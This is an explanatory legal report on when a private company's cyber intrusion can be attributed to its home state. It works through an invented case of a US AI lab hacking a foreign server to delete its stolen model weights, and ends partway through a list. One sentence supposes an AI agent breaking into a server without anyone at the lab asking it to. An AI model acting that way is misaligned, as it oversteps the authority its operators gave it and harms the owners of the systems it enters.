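# When other states treat a private company's cyber intrusion as an act of its home government

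## What it means to blame a state for a company's intrusion

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a country must answer for a wrong against another country. Its core cases concern officials such as soldiers, police, ministers and judges. Private companies fit less well because they belong to a country but don't normally act for it. Cyber operations have made this problem more important. Schmitt and Watts (2016) pointed out in *Beyond state-centrism* that groups and firms outside government can now sometimes match or surpass states in what they do to foreign computers. A government that finds a foreign company inside its country's systems therefore has to decide whether to blame only the company or also its home state.

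The rest of this report uses an invented example as its base case. A frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) has its offices in the United States. It discovers that someone has stolen its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Its engineers find a copy on a server in another country, break into the server and delete the file. Nobody at the lab tells the US government. The United States is the home state, where the company is based and whose law governs it. The country with the server is called the victim state only because of the break-in, and the thief may well live there too.

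### Three senses of "attribution"

Officials in the victim state may use "attribution" to mean three different things. Technical attribution identifies the machines and people behind an intrusion. Public attribution, which lawyers often call political attribution, is a government's open statement about who carried out or backed the intrusion. Legal attribution is the finding, under international law, that a person's or company's act counts as the act of a state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by two Chinese and two European lawyers, treats technical findings as the usual evidence for the other two kinds. It adds that a political accusation cannot by itself justify legal retaliation.

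In the base case, technical, political and legal attribution can each produce a different answer. Suppose the victim state's investigators trace the intrusion to the lab's network, and even to two particular engineers. The technical attribution is then to the lab. The foreign minister, in the middle of a trade dispute with Washington, blames the United States on television. The ministry's lawyers then read the investigators' file, find no order, no contract and no official who knew, and advise that the act is not legally attributable to any state.

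A government can also reach a legal finding without announcing it. *Attribution*, a collection of governments' legal positions from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, includes a 2019 French statement that a victim state need not publicly name the state it finds responsible for an unlawful cyberattack. The German government said in 2021 that when the EU puts a person or company on its cyber sanctions list, Germany is not legally attributing anything to a state. Germany could therefore support sanctions on the AI lab without holding the United States responsible for the intrusion.

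Finland's government treats public attribution as mainly a political choice, but one that may have legal effects if the statement includes a finding that the other state broke international law. A minister who says "the Americans did this" is making an accusation, while one who says "the United States violated our sovereignty" is also making a legal claim. Outsiders often cannot tell how much legal analysis supports either statement, because many governments, including the American one, maintain that international law does not oblige them to publish their evidence.

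### Four answers open to the victim state

Once the victim state knows that the lab did it, it has four legal answers to choose from.

The break-in may be only a private crime. This is the default, and the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, explains it in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). In theory, the law could hold a state responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. It does not, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The lab's engineers can still be liable under domestic law. Schmitt and Watts note that a private hack may break the laws of several countries at once, including the country where the hackers launched it and the country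 where it took effect.

A victim state may instead blame the home state for failing to prevent the break-in. The government is then responsible for its own inaction, and the company's act is not attributed to it. The Commission gives the example of an embassy seized by private people. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied similar reasoning in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that a state that does not take proper care to regulate private polluters is responsible for that failure, so the question of attributing the polluters' conduct to the state does not arise. A victim state would struggle to use this argument in the base case, where Washington knew nothing. It might have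 a stronger case if American authorities learned of the break-in afterwards and did nothing. In the 1920s, after members of an international border commission were murdered in Greece, jurists advising the League of Nations said a state could be responsible for neglecting to pursue and try the culprits, as well as for neglecting to prevent the crime.

A state may also be responsible for backing a group whose hacks don't count as the state's own acts. Schmitt and Watts, drawing on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, argue that a state commits a wrong of its own if it finances or trains such a group for cyber operations against another state. They have in mind insurgents and similar groups, whose purpose is to fight or coerce a government. A lab that wants its file back is not much like those groups. Even if Washington had paid for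 the operation, the victim state would still need to explain which obligation the payment breached.

The most serious accusation is that the break-in was the home state's own act, as if a government agency had carried it out. To support it, the victim state needs a link between the lab and the government that the base case lacks, such as a law giving the lab governmental powers, an official's order or control, or a later decision by the US government to adopt the intrusion as its own.

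The decision to blame a state for a company's intrusion governs what the victim state may do next, because countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that press a state to stop or make amends) are lawful only against a state that has broken international law. According to CCDCOE, a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state also breaks international law, even if it had reasonable grounds for its mistake.

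### Attribution is half of the test

Under Article 2 of the Commission's text, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation it owes. The Commission treated these as separate requirements, so proof that the lab acted for Washington would not establish whether the act was lawful.

The victim state generally does not have to prove that anyone in the US government meant harm, unless the particular obligation includes a mental element. It does not always have to prove damage either, although damage becomes important when it asks for compensation. American law does not decide whether the United States has committed an international wrong. Under Article 3, if Congress passed a statute letting companies retrieve stolen data from foreign servers, the United States could not use the statute as a defence to an act attributable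 to it. A breach of American hacking law is also not an international wrong for that reason alone.

The victim state therefore has to name an obligation. Three are the usual candidates:

- **Sovereignty:** a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.
- **Non-intervention:** a state may not coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its elections or its economic system.
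- **The ban on force:** a state may not threaten or use force against another, a rule in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

If US officials, rather than the company, deleted the weights, neither the rule against intervention nor the rule against the use of force would seem to fit well. Schmitt and Watts observe that hacks against companies generally fall outside the rule against intervention because they are not meant to force the country's government into any decision. The threshold for a use of force is uncertain. In their view, physical damage to the server would clearly cross it, and they would extend the idea of damage to equipment that stops working until someone repairs it. They count reinstalling the data on which a purpose-built system depends as repair. By that reasoning, a machine that existed only to run the stolen model would be a harder case than an ordinary storage server, but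 most lawyers would probably hesitate to call the deletion of one file a use of force.

The case that such an intrusion is unlawful therefore rests almost entirely on sovereignty. Schmitt and Watts think a state violates another state's sovereignty if it gets into a system there without authority and alters or destroys data. They admit that this is a broad view. The first Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of the law of cyber warfare that Schmitt edited, records agreement among its experts only that an operation which causes damage violates sovereignty. Schmitt and Watts are categorical, though, that only states can violate sovereignty. A hack that is not attributable to a state does not do so, however destructive it is, and neither does the lab when it deletes the file on its own account.

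Governments disagree even on whether sovereignty in cyberspace is a rule that a state can break. Some treat it as a free-standing obligation, which an intrusion can breach without coercion or force. Others treat it as a background principle from which more specific rules, such as non-intervention, derive. An earlier CCDCOE survey listed Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran and the Netherlands as holding the first view, and only the United Kingdom as holding the second, with support from the US Department of Defense. The British government had set out its doubts about a cyber-specific rule in a 2018 statement, which CCDCOE also reproduces.

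The location of the server could therefore change the result. If it were in Lyon, the French government could rely on its 2019 position, which Chatham House summarises as holding that unauthorised state intrusions into French systems may violate sovereignty. The British government would have trouble making the same complaint about a server in Leeds without abandoning its own view of the law. The American military's sympathy for the British view also matters, because the United States is the home state here and could argue that even a deletion by its own officials broke no rule.

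The trend favours the French side, up to a point. The Defense Department once judged it too early to say whether sovereignty applied to cyberspace as it does elsewhere. Some 25 years later, Kułaga found that most state positions lean towards accepting that it does. That finding does not show agreement on a free-standing rule, and it leaves open how serious an intrusion must be to violate sovereignty. UN negotiations have not settled the disagreement. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of the UN working group on digital security that ran from 2021 to 2025, reports that the group's final text records diverse views on sovereignty, state responsibility and due diligence. (Due diligence is a state's duty to take feasible steps against harm to other states that it knows is coming from its territory.) The subject has since moved to a permanent UN forum, whose plenary session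 again had international law on its agenda (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

### How much weight the two main texts carry

Most arguments about the base case run through two documents, neither of which is a treaty.

The International Law Commission's 2001 text, usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, carries much more weight. The UN General Assembly took note of it in a resolution of December 2001, but states have not turned it into a convention. Its force comes from customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. The evidence of custom is strong for Articles 4 to 11, which contain the tests for attribution. Chen and colleagues cite a UN count of 163 cases, with 392 references to the Articles, between 2001 and January 2016, and later compilations have added to it. The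 International Court of Justice applied the rules as well-established custom in 2025. Ireland's government stated the usual position in 2023, which is that the Articles are not themselves binding but largely reflect binding rules.

The International Law Commission described its work as partly codification and partly "progressive development", so not every article has the same standing. States may also create special rules for a particular field, and lawyers still dispute whether any exist for cyber operations. Gronke and Steinbrecher list Iran and Pakistan among the governments in the UN talks that saw no consensus on attribution. Even so, a victim state would struggle to argue that the Articles cover a company acting alone, because the Commission called its attribution rules "limitative", meaning that without a special undertaking, a state is not responsible for conduct that falls outside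 them.

Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, applies the older law to cyber operations. CCDCOE commissioned it, but a guide published by Just Security explains that NATO only accredits the centre and that the manual contains the views of 19 experts, correcting journalists who had labelled the first manual "NATO doctrine". Schmitt writes in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that the experts acted in a personal capacity and set out to restate the law as it stood in June 2016, without proposing improvements. They adopted each rule by consensus and used the commentary to record where they or governments disagreed. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations commented unofficially on the drafts.

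The manual is useful mainly because there is so little else. States keep most of their cyber operations secret and seldom explain in public what they think the law permits, so customary law is hard to identify. But a rule in the manual binds a state only if it describes customary law correctly, and it may not always do so. The experts agreed unanimously that sovereignty is a free-standing rule, for example, but the British government was not persuaded. Schmitt directed both Tallinn projects, so the manual and his article with Watts are not independent sources.

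A small change in the facts can change which of the four answers fits the base case. The following sections change one fact at a time. For example, an official orders the intrusion, the lab holds a government contract, the US government hears of the plan and does nothing, or an AI agent breaks in without anyone at the lab asking it to.

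## Acts a state orders, controls or adopts

By default, the break-in in the base case is the lab's own act. The Dutch and Japanese governments apply that default to cyberspace in statements that CCDCOE collects. The victim state can treat the break-in as an act of the lab's home government only if the lab falls under an exception.

Three exceptions in the Articles on State Responsibility matter here. Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as its ministries, courts and armed forces. Article 8 covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls, and Article 11 covers conduct that it later adopts. The next section discusses Article 5, on companies that a law empowers to do governmental work. Tallinn Manual 2.0 covers state organs in Rule 15 and the contents of Articles 8 and 11 in Rule 17. The United States endorsed all three exceptions in a 2016 statement, so if a victim state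 blamed the United States for a lab's intrusion, the American government would probably dispute the facts rather than the attribution rules.

### Companies that are really part of the state

A state is responsible for anything its organs do in an official capacity, even when they disobey orders. Once the victim state shows that an organ carried out the intrusion, it doesn't need to show who ordered it. Chen and colleagues give US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency as clear examples of state organs. A privately owned AI lab is not a state organ under American law.

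A government can't escape responsibility by leaving a body off its list of agencies. If a company depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument, international law treats it as an organ of the state even if domestic law doesn't. Chen and colleagues imagine a government that puts a private security company and some government agencies into one team to handle a cyber emergency, and keeps full authority over the team's actions. The team could count as an organ even if no statute mentions it.

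Few bodies would meet the standard of complete dependence. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (*Nicaragua*, 1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government with American money, weapons and training, were in effect part of the American forces. The Court accepted that the contras had depended completely on this aid in the early years. But they kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid from October 1984, and the Court found no clear evidence that Washington had actually used its leverage to control all their activities. It therefore declined to treat them as an American organ. An AI lab with investors, paying customers and managers who can turn the government down is much further from complete dependence than the contras.

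State ownership isn't enough either. In its commentary, the International Law Commission treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even if a government is the only shareholder and a special law created the company. It cites a case in which a state-owned company's seizure of property was not the state's act, because nobody could show that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The company's conduct is the state's act if the government uses its ownership to bring about that particular result. So even if the US government bought every share in the lab, the break-in would still be the lab's own act unless officials used their votes or board seats to make it happen.

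### Instructions, direction and control

Under Article 8, an act is the state's if the person or group who carried it out was in fact doing so on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Shrivastava (2022), in *Error 404*, an analysis of the case law on cyber operations, notes that most courts use "direction" and "control" interchangeably. The International Law Commission treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so any one is enough, and Chen and colleagues give each its own meaning.

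**Instructions** are the simplest link. The state orders or asks a private party to do something, and the private party does it. The instruction need not be detailed, but it has to concern the operation in question. A general understanding that the two sides are working together is not enough. Anything the company does beyond what the state asked for is the company's own act. The Commission adds that a state that gives a lawful instruction generally doesn't take on the risk that someone will carry it out unlawfully. Shrivastava considers instructions a narrow ground that states rarely invoke. This ground may matter more for companies than it has for rebels, because companies often work from written orders and keep their emails.

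**Direction** is a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides the private party without spelling out each step. Chen and colleagues suggest Stuxnet, malware that took years of work and sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, as a possible example if someone proves who was behind it. Courts and scholars have said little about direction, so a victim state that relied on it alone would be making an untested argument.

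**Control** has caused most of the litigation. On the majority view, called effective control, the state must control the specific operation from start to finish and keep the power to make it fail. Chen and colleagues take an example from Tallinn Manual 2.0 in which a government secretly hires a software company to put malicious code into a product popular abroad, oversees the work, and makes sure the product reaches the intended targets. Control also differs from instructions when the company disobeys. The Commission says that a state that had effective control of the operation remains responsible even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

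### What the courts decided

The phrase "effective control" comes from Nicaragua, where the Court reached opposite results for two sets of people who were taking American money.

The CIA hired operatives from Latin American countries and called them "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". In early 1984, people in the agency's pay laid mines in Nicaraguan ports, acting on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents. Such operatives also blew up an underwater oil pipeline at Puerto Sandino and attacked the port of Corinto, destroying five storage tanks. The CIA supplied a mother ship, and the American government provided speedboats, guns and ammunition. Although Nicaragua never proved that American military personnel took a direct part, the Court attributed these operations to the United States because its agents had helped plan, direct and support them.

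The Court treated the contras differently, although the United States had financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised their main force. According to a former leader of that force, the CIA had chosen or approved its commanders, pressed it to launch offensives, and told it first to spare farms and crops and later to destroy them. American officials passed on the positions of Sandinista troops. The Court found that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers.

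Nicaragua asked the Court to hold the United States responsible for killings, kidnappings and torture by the contras, and the Court refused. Even a decisive American role in funding the force, selecting its targets and planning its operations was not enough without evidence that the United States had directed or enforced the abuses. The Court reasoned that the contras could have committed them without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

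Two smaller findings are relevant to companies. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that every contra offensive had followed a new payment from Washington. The Court replied that an offensive may well have to wait for money, but that this doesn't show that the payer planned it. The Court also considered an air attack on Managua's airport in September 1983. A press report said that the rebels had bought the aircraft from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the raid, and the Court struck it from the list of American operations. By much the same reasoning, a company's purchase of a hacking tool from an intelligence agency doesn't by itself show that the agency planned the company's intrusion.

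The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought this test was too strict. In 1999 its appeals chamber heard the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against non-Serb civilians. Some charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. They held that overall control was enough for an organised group. The state must support the group with money, training or equipment and also help organise, coordinate or plan its activity, but it need not order any particular operation. They reasoned that members of a group with a hierarchy follow their commanders, so a state that controls the group as a whole need not instruct each member. They kept a stricter requirement for individuals and loosely organised groups. Shrivastava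 thinks American support for the contras could have met the Tadić test.

The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), known as the Bosnian Genocide judgment, dealt with Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide, above all for the Bosnian Serb army's killing of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia. Belgrade had given the army a great deal of money and military help, but the army wasn't an organ of the Yugoslav state, because the Bosnian Serb leaders had real room to decide for themselves and had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy. Bosnia also hadn't proved that Belgrade instructed or effectively controlled the massacre. The Court did find that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide.

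Bosnia had asked the Court to use the overall control test, and the Court refused for two main reasons. First, the tribunal in Tadić was trying an individual and needed to know whether a war was international. The state involvement that makes a war international may be looser than the involvement that makes a state responsible for a particular crime within it. Second, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the Court thought overall control stretched the link between the state and the act nearly to breaking point.

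Cassese (2007), who had been one of the judges in Tadić, answered that the case had been about state responsibility. He argued that critics ought to show that the practice of states and courts contradicts the overall control test for organised armed groups, and that decisions since 1999 supported it. His reply somewhat weakens the Court's first reason, because the Tadić judges had openly worked from the law of state responsibility. It does less to weaken the second, which is about how far responsibility should extend. Most courts and scholars have since sided with the International Court of Justice, and Tallinn Manual 2.0 does too.

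### Is effective control too strict for cyber operations?

Some scholars think that a test developed for guerrilla wars works badly for hacking. Put step by step, their argument runs like this:

1. Under effective control, the victim state must show that another government controlled the particular intrusion.
2. A government can make an intrusion possible without controlling it, by handing over money, a tool or a list of targets and leaving the rest to the recipients.
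3. Help of this kind leaves little proof of command, because the contacts are informal and the hackers hide their tracks.
4. A government that knows this can keep its involvement just under the threshold and still enjoy the results.
5. The law should not let a government avoid responsibility by arranging its support in that way.
6. So the law should use a looser test for cyber operations, such as overall control.

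After Nicaragua, the second step is hard to deny. The third confuses a problem of evidence with a problem of law. Norway's government said in 2021 that a state's link to hackers may be technically hard to establish, but that this is a question of evidence and doesn't mean the law is unclear. An investigator who can't find messages between officials and a company may not find proof of joint planning either, and the overall control test still requires some. That looser test therefore helps mainly where the general relationship is easy to prove but the specific order isn't. Companies with public government contracts could easily be in that position, so the choice of test matters more for them than for an anonymous gang.

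Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. A looser test would cover governments that use others to avoid responsibility, but it would also make governments answer for acts they did not choose. Suppose the US government pays for the lab's security team and helps plan its defences against model theft. The team then breaks into a foreign server on its own initiative, and the officials would have forbidden it if asked. Under the overall control test, the funding and joint planning might be enough to attribute the break-in to the US government, and the victim state could then take countermeasures against the United States. Under the effective control test, the break-in would remain the lab's own act. This seems the better answer, since the officials neither ordered the operation nor had any chance to stop it. Shrivastava cites the legal scholar Marco Roscini, who argues that the conservative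 tests should be kept because false attribution is especially likely in cyberspace.

The overall control test might also be less useful than its supporters hope. Chen and colleagues point out that the Tadić judges designed it for organised armed groups, while many hacker collectives are loosely organised and share a government's ideology without taking its orders. A company has a hierarchy, so it would meet the organisation requirement more easily than most hackers. But an AI lab is not an armed group, and nobody has settled whether the test extends to ordinary businesses.

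According to Shrivastava, the lawyer Peter Stockburger suggested in 2017 that an even looser test, "control and capabilities", was forming in customary law. It would be based on circumstances such as where the group and the state are located, whether they share a motive, their technical abilities, and how much influence the state has over the group. Stockburger relied mainly on three American accusations, against North Korea, Russia and Iran. Shrivastava objects that the American government itself has reaffirmed the ordinary "direction or control" test, and that a few statements from one powerful country can't make law for all the others. A test like Stockburger's would also create a difficulty in the base case, because the lab is in the United States, shares Washington's interest in stopping the theft of American models, and has the skills to break into a server. The break-in could start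 to look like an act of the American government mostly because the lab is American.

The critics are right that the strict test leaves a gap. In Nicaragua, the Court held a state responsible for its support alone, but that approach rarely works when the target is a company's server. This gap seems a better reason to place stronger duties on states that help hackers than to treat the hackers' acts as the state's own.

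### What governments say about the test

Governments have mostly kept to the traditional rules, although fewer have endorsed effective control than some summaries suggest. Shrivastava lists twelve states that affirmed "effective control" or instructions in a 2021 UN compendium, including Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan, Romania, Russia and the United Kingdom. Many statements in CCDCOE's collection only repeat the wording of Article 8, which doesn't specify how much control is necessary.

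Four governments clearly chose the stricter test, effective control. The Netherlands said in 2019 that the threshold is high and that a financial contribution doesn't meet it. Brazil said in 2021 that a victim must prove effective control over the operations, and that the difficulty of tracing hackers doesn't justify a lower standard. Norway also used the term "effective control" that year. Ireland adopted the test in 2023, citing the Nicaragua and Bosnian Genocide judgments.

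Japan's 2021 statement quotes Article 8 and calls Articles 4 to 11 a "useful reference", but does not choose between the two tests. Romania would determine the required degree of control from the case law of the International Court of Justice and other tribunals, so it could still accept the Tadić test. A 2012 American statement referred only to "a sufficient degree of control". The British Attorney General's 2022 speech did not choose a test either, but it is one of the few statements to mention companies. The Attorney General said that a state which directs or controls a ransomware gang is as responsible for the gang's operations as it would be for those of an armed group or a corporation.

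Germany's 2021 position may be the most helpful for a case about an AI lab. It requires the government to have control over a specific cyber operation or set of operations, but the government need not understand every detail, especially the technical ones. Under this position, American officials who ran an operation through the lab could not escape responsibility by saying they never understood how the engineers got into the server.

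Newer statements have not moved the law towards the looser test of overall control. Chen and colleagues cite a December 2024 joint declaration by the EU and its member states as support for applying Articles 8 and 11 to cyberspace, but do not list it with the governments that specifically chose effective control. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported overall control in its 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, but it is not a state and was writing about the law of war. Chen and colleagues accept that overall control could one day become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states adopt it in practice, but think it is too early to say this has happened. According to Shrivastava, Brazil and Finland had already denied that any special rule exists.

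### Adopting an act after the event

A government that had no part in an intrusion can still become responsible for it later. Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of the state "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980) judgment, better known as Tehran Hostages. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took the people inside hostage. A few days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States, and after the seizure he congratulated the militants. The Court held that neither step made the seizure Iran's own act. A general call to action was not an order to take the embassy, and congratulations afterwards did not change the fact that the militants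 had acted independently. (Iran was still responsible for failing to protect the building.)

On 17 November Khomeini went further, decreeing that the occupation would go on and the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities followed this policy and repeated it in public. The Court held that from then on the occupation was an act of Iran and the militants were Iran's agents.

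The leader first approved the seizure by praising what others had done. His second approval had a different legal result because he decided that the seizure should continue and used it to press his government's demands. The International Law Commission made a similar distinction. Governments often endorse other people's conduct in a general sense without accepting responsibility for it. Chen and colleagues add that adoption must be clear and explicit and come from the highest level of government, and that a state doesn't adopt an act by quietly benefiting from it.

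Ireland describes the rule less strictly. It says that a state is responsible for a cyber operation where it "essentially takes ownership" of it, and that this might be inferred from the state's support, approval or acquiescence. Read literally, this would let the victim state rely on favourable comments, or even silence, to show adoption. Ireland probably means only that these can be evidence of adoption, since approval alone was not enough in the judgment it cites.

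Cyber operations also raise a problem of timing. Iran adopted an occupation that was still going on and that it could have ended. Deleting a file takes seconds, so a cyber operation may be over before a government comments on it. The Commission thought that a clear and unqualified adoption can cover conduct that has already ended, but attribution then depends almost entirely on what the government says. The case is easier if the intruder is still inside the server. Chen and colleagues mention a suggestion in Tallinn Manual 2.0 that a state may adopt a private operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to shut it down.

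### Three changes to the base case

Suppose first that an official at a US security agency asks the lab to break into the foreign server and delete the model, and the lab agrees. The request counts as an instruction under Article 8, so the deletion is an act of the United States. This holds even if the lab was free to refuse or was glad to be asked, and even if the official didn't say how to get in. It also holds if the official had no authority to make the request, provided that he made it in his official role and not, say, as a friend of the chief executive.

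The wording of the request could still change the result. If the official asked the lab to "deal with" the stolen copy and everybody understood this to mean a break-in, the victim state has a good case. If he asked the lab to write to the hosting company and demand that it remove the file, but the engineers hacked the server instead, the United States gave a lawful instruction and the hack is the lab's own act. If he asked the lab to delete one file and the engineers wiped every machine in the data centre, the Commission would ask whether the extra damage was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Destroying other customers' data seems clearly to go beyond it, so the United States would be responsible for the lost model but probably not for the rest of the damage.

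Now suppose that an intelligence agency knows where the lab's missing model is, and an official gives the lab, which has been looking for it, only the server's address and asks for nothing. The break-in is probably still a private act. The United States gave the contras the positions of enemy troops, along with much else, and the Court still did not attribute their abuses to it. The overall control test wouldn't clearly help the victim state either, because one tip is neither continuing support nor joint planning.

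Small additions to these facts could make the break-in an act of the United States. If the official said when to go in, asked for reports during the operation and kept the power to call it off, that would start to look like effective control. If officials handed over the address after weeks of meetings in which they explained how much they wanted the file gone, the victim state could argue that this amounted to a request. Even without such facts, if an official hands over the address knowing what the lab will do with it, the victim state has a reason to complain that Washington failed to prevent the break-in.

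In the last variant, the US government learns of the break-in from the news, and the commerce secretary calls the engineers patriots. That praise doesn't amount to adoption, because even Khomeini's congratulations did not turn the seizure of an embassy into an act of Iran, and a cabinet member's praise for a finished deletion is weaker grounds for attribution. The operation would become an act of the United States if the president announced that the country took responsibility for it as its own. Attribution might also be possible if the engineers had left themselves a way back into the server and the White House told them to keep it open until the other government handed over the thieves. That would be close to what Iran did on 17 November, but the conduct would be attributable to the United States only from the date of the decision, unless the White House also adopted the original break-in.

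If a commerce secretary publicly praises a company's intrusion, the victim state may suspect that the government was involved beforehand. A public statement can be evidence of earlier involvement even if it doesn't adopt the act. Nine days after the attack on the Nicaraguan port of Corinto, a reporter asked President Reagan whether the CIA should be helping to plan such raids. Reagan declined to discuss any particular operation but defended a country's right to covert action. The International Court of Justice treated his answer as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, though not necessarily that its personnel had taken a direct part. The commerce secretary's praise might not prove even that much.

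## Companies authorised to act for a government

A government can be responsible for a company's cyber intrusion without ordering it, if it has given the company some of its own powers. Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers people and companies that are not organs of the state but that its law empowers "to exercise elements of the governmental authority". Their acts in that capacity count as acts of the state. A typical example is a private firm that guards a prison. If the guards beat a prisoner while doing that job, the government is responsible even though the firm employs them. Maddocks (2019), in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*, explains that the rule exists to stop governments from escaping responsibility by outsourcing the work of their own officials.

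Under Article 8, the victim state has to show that officials instructed, directed or controlled the company in the particular operation. Under Article 5, it doesn't have to show any control, and the home state is responsible even if the company decided for itself when and how to act. But the victim state must show that the work was governmental, that the home state's law gave the company the power to do it, and that the company was doing that work when it broke in.

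Judges don't always agree on which article applies. In the Nicaragua case, the majority attributed the port attacks to the United States largely because the CIA's hired operatives had acted on its instructions. Judge Roberto Ago, who had earlier written reports on state responsibility for the International Law Commission, also attributed the attacks to the United States, but because he thought it had empowered the operatives to exercise governmental authority.

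### Is hacking abroad a government's work?

The Commission chose not to define governmental authority, and accepted that its meaning depends partly on a society's history and traditions. Policing, detention and combat are clearly governmental. For harder cases, Maddocks asks whether a company could lawfully do the same thing for a private client, which she calls the "private person" test. A railway company can sell tickets to anyone, but it can arrest people only if the state gives it police powers.

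By this test, hacking foreign servers seems to be a governmental activity in the United States, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, forbids companies from breaking into other people's computers, no matter who is paying. Some American commentators had proposed a list of government-approved firms that could hack back on behalf of victims. Maddocks thought these firms' work would probably count as an exercise of governmental authority.

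Contractors supply the US military with tools for breaking into foreign systems, but only uniformed personnel may do the hacking, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). A Senate defence bill would let contractors gain access to foreign systems under the direction of US Cyber Command. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), the bill would still not let them disrupt or destroy anything, which American law does not currently permit.

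One objection is that private companies already do much of this work. Microsoft carried out six takedowns of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) before it began running them with the US government. Maddocks replies that a function doesn't stop being governmental because companies have taken it up. Even so, Microsoft's takedowns were not necessarily acts of the United States, because the government had not delegated anything to it. Microsoft did get permission from American courts, but it is unsettled whether a court's permission is enough to empower a company under Article 5.

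Article 5 also excludes self-help under laws that let citizens in general defend themselves. If Congress allowed every American company to retrieve stolen data from foreign servers, the retrievals might remain private acts, whereas a licence for ten chosen companies would probably make them acts of the United States. It seems odd that a government could reduce its responsibility by letting more people hack. Maddocks might resist this result, judging by her view of armed guards on merchant ships. Governments lifted their bans on such guards because of Somali piracy. She argues that the guards exercise governmental authority, even though they act under ordinary laws of self-defence, because other citizens don't have the same powers.

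### Does a contract empower a company by law?

Article 5 requires that "the law of that State" empower the company. The Commission's own commentary mentions security firms "contracted to act as prison guards", although a strict reading of the article would exclude most outsourcing because a contract is not a law. James Crawford, who steered the Articles to completion, thought that a law allowing an agency to hand over a public function by contract counts as the empowering law. He also accepted executive orders. The commentary adds that the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, though in Crawford's view it need not list every task.

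Maddocks goes further and argues that a delegation should count even if it breaks the state's own law. Her main example is the Shabbiha, civilians whom the Syrian government armed and used against protesters, apparently without legal basis. A strict reading of Article 5 would help Syria because it had ignored its own rules. She points out that Ago's first draft in 1971 did not require domestic law to empower the company. Japan later proposed deleting the words "by the law of that State", and the International Court of Justice has twice described the rule without those words.

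Maddocks's argument is fair, but there is little evidence that customary law has dropped the requirement that a law empower the company. Both times, the Court was only explaining why the rule did not apply. The Commission considered removing the requirement but kept it, and Maddocks finds little state practice either way. A victim state would do better to identify such a law if it can. Even on her view, the government must have taken some positive step, so American authorities who merely do nothing while companies hack back have not empowered them.

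### When a company goes beyond its orders

If a state organ, or a company covered by Article 5, acts in its official capacity, Article 7 treats its conduct as the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". A claims commission explained in a 1926 case between the United States and Mexico that soldiers who loot or injure people are always disobeying some order, so if disobedience made their acts private, no state would ever have to pay for them.

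The difficult question is whether the person was still acting officially. In 1929 another commission held Mexico responsible for two army officers who shot a Frenchman after he refused to give them money, because they had acted under cover of their rank and used means that it gave them. Maddocks applies the same reasoning to the private interrogators who abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, because they used abuse to do the job the United States had hired them for. By contrast, an employee of a government security contractor who commits cybercrime on the side is acting privately.

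Tallinn Manual 2.0 gives the example of a company that a government has empowered to defend official networks by passive means only, but that hacks back at an attacker anyway. In that example, the hack is an act of the state because it was incidental to defending the networks.

Article 7 leaves out companies that merely act on instructions under Article 8, for good reason. A company with public powers keeps them from one job to the next, and the state that granted them bears the risk of misuse, as it does with its police. A company that has agreed to one request has no such powers, and its only link to the state is that request, so the state is not responsible if the company does something else. The exceptions are incidental harm and operations under the state's effective control.

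### The American programme of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme for vetted US companies to hack foreign cybercrime groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* puts two directors in charge, one each from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Companies may carry out surveillance operations, in which they secretly enter a system to collect information, and effects operations, in which they disrupt or destroy systems or data, for example by deleting a stolen file.

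Several clauses bear on attribution:

- The directors must review every proposed operation and give the company "written approval and direction" before it acts.
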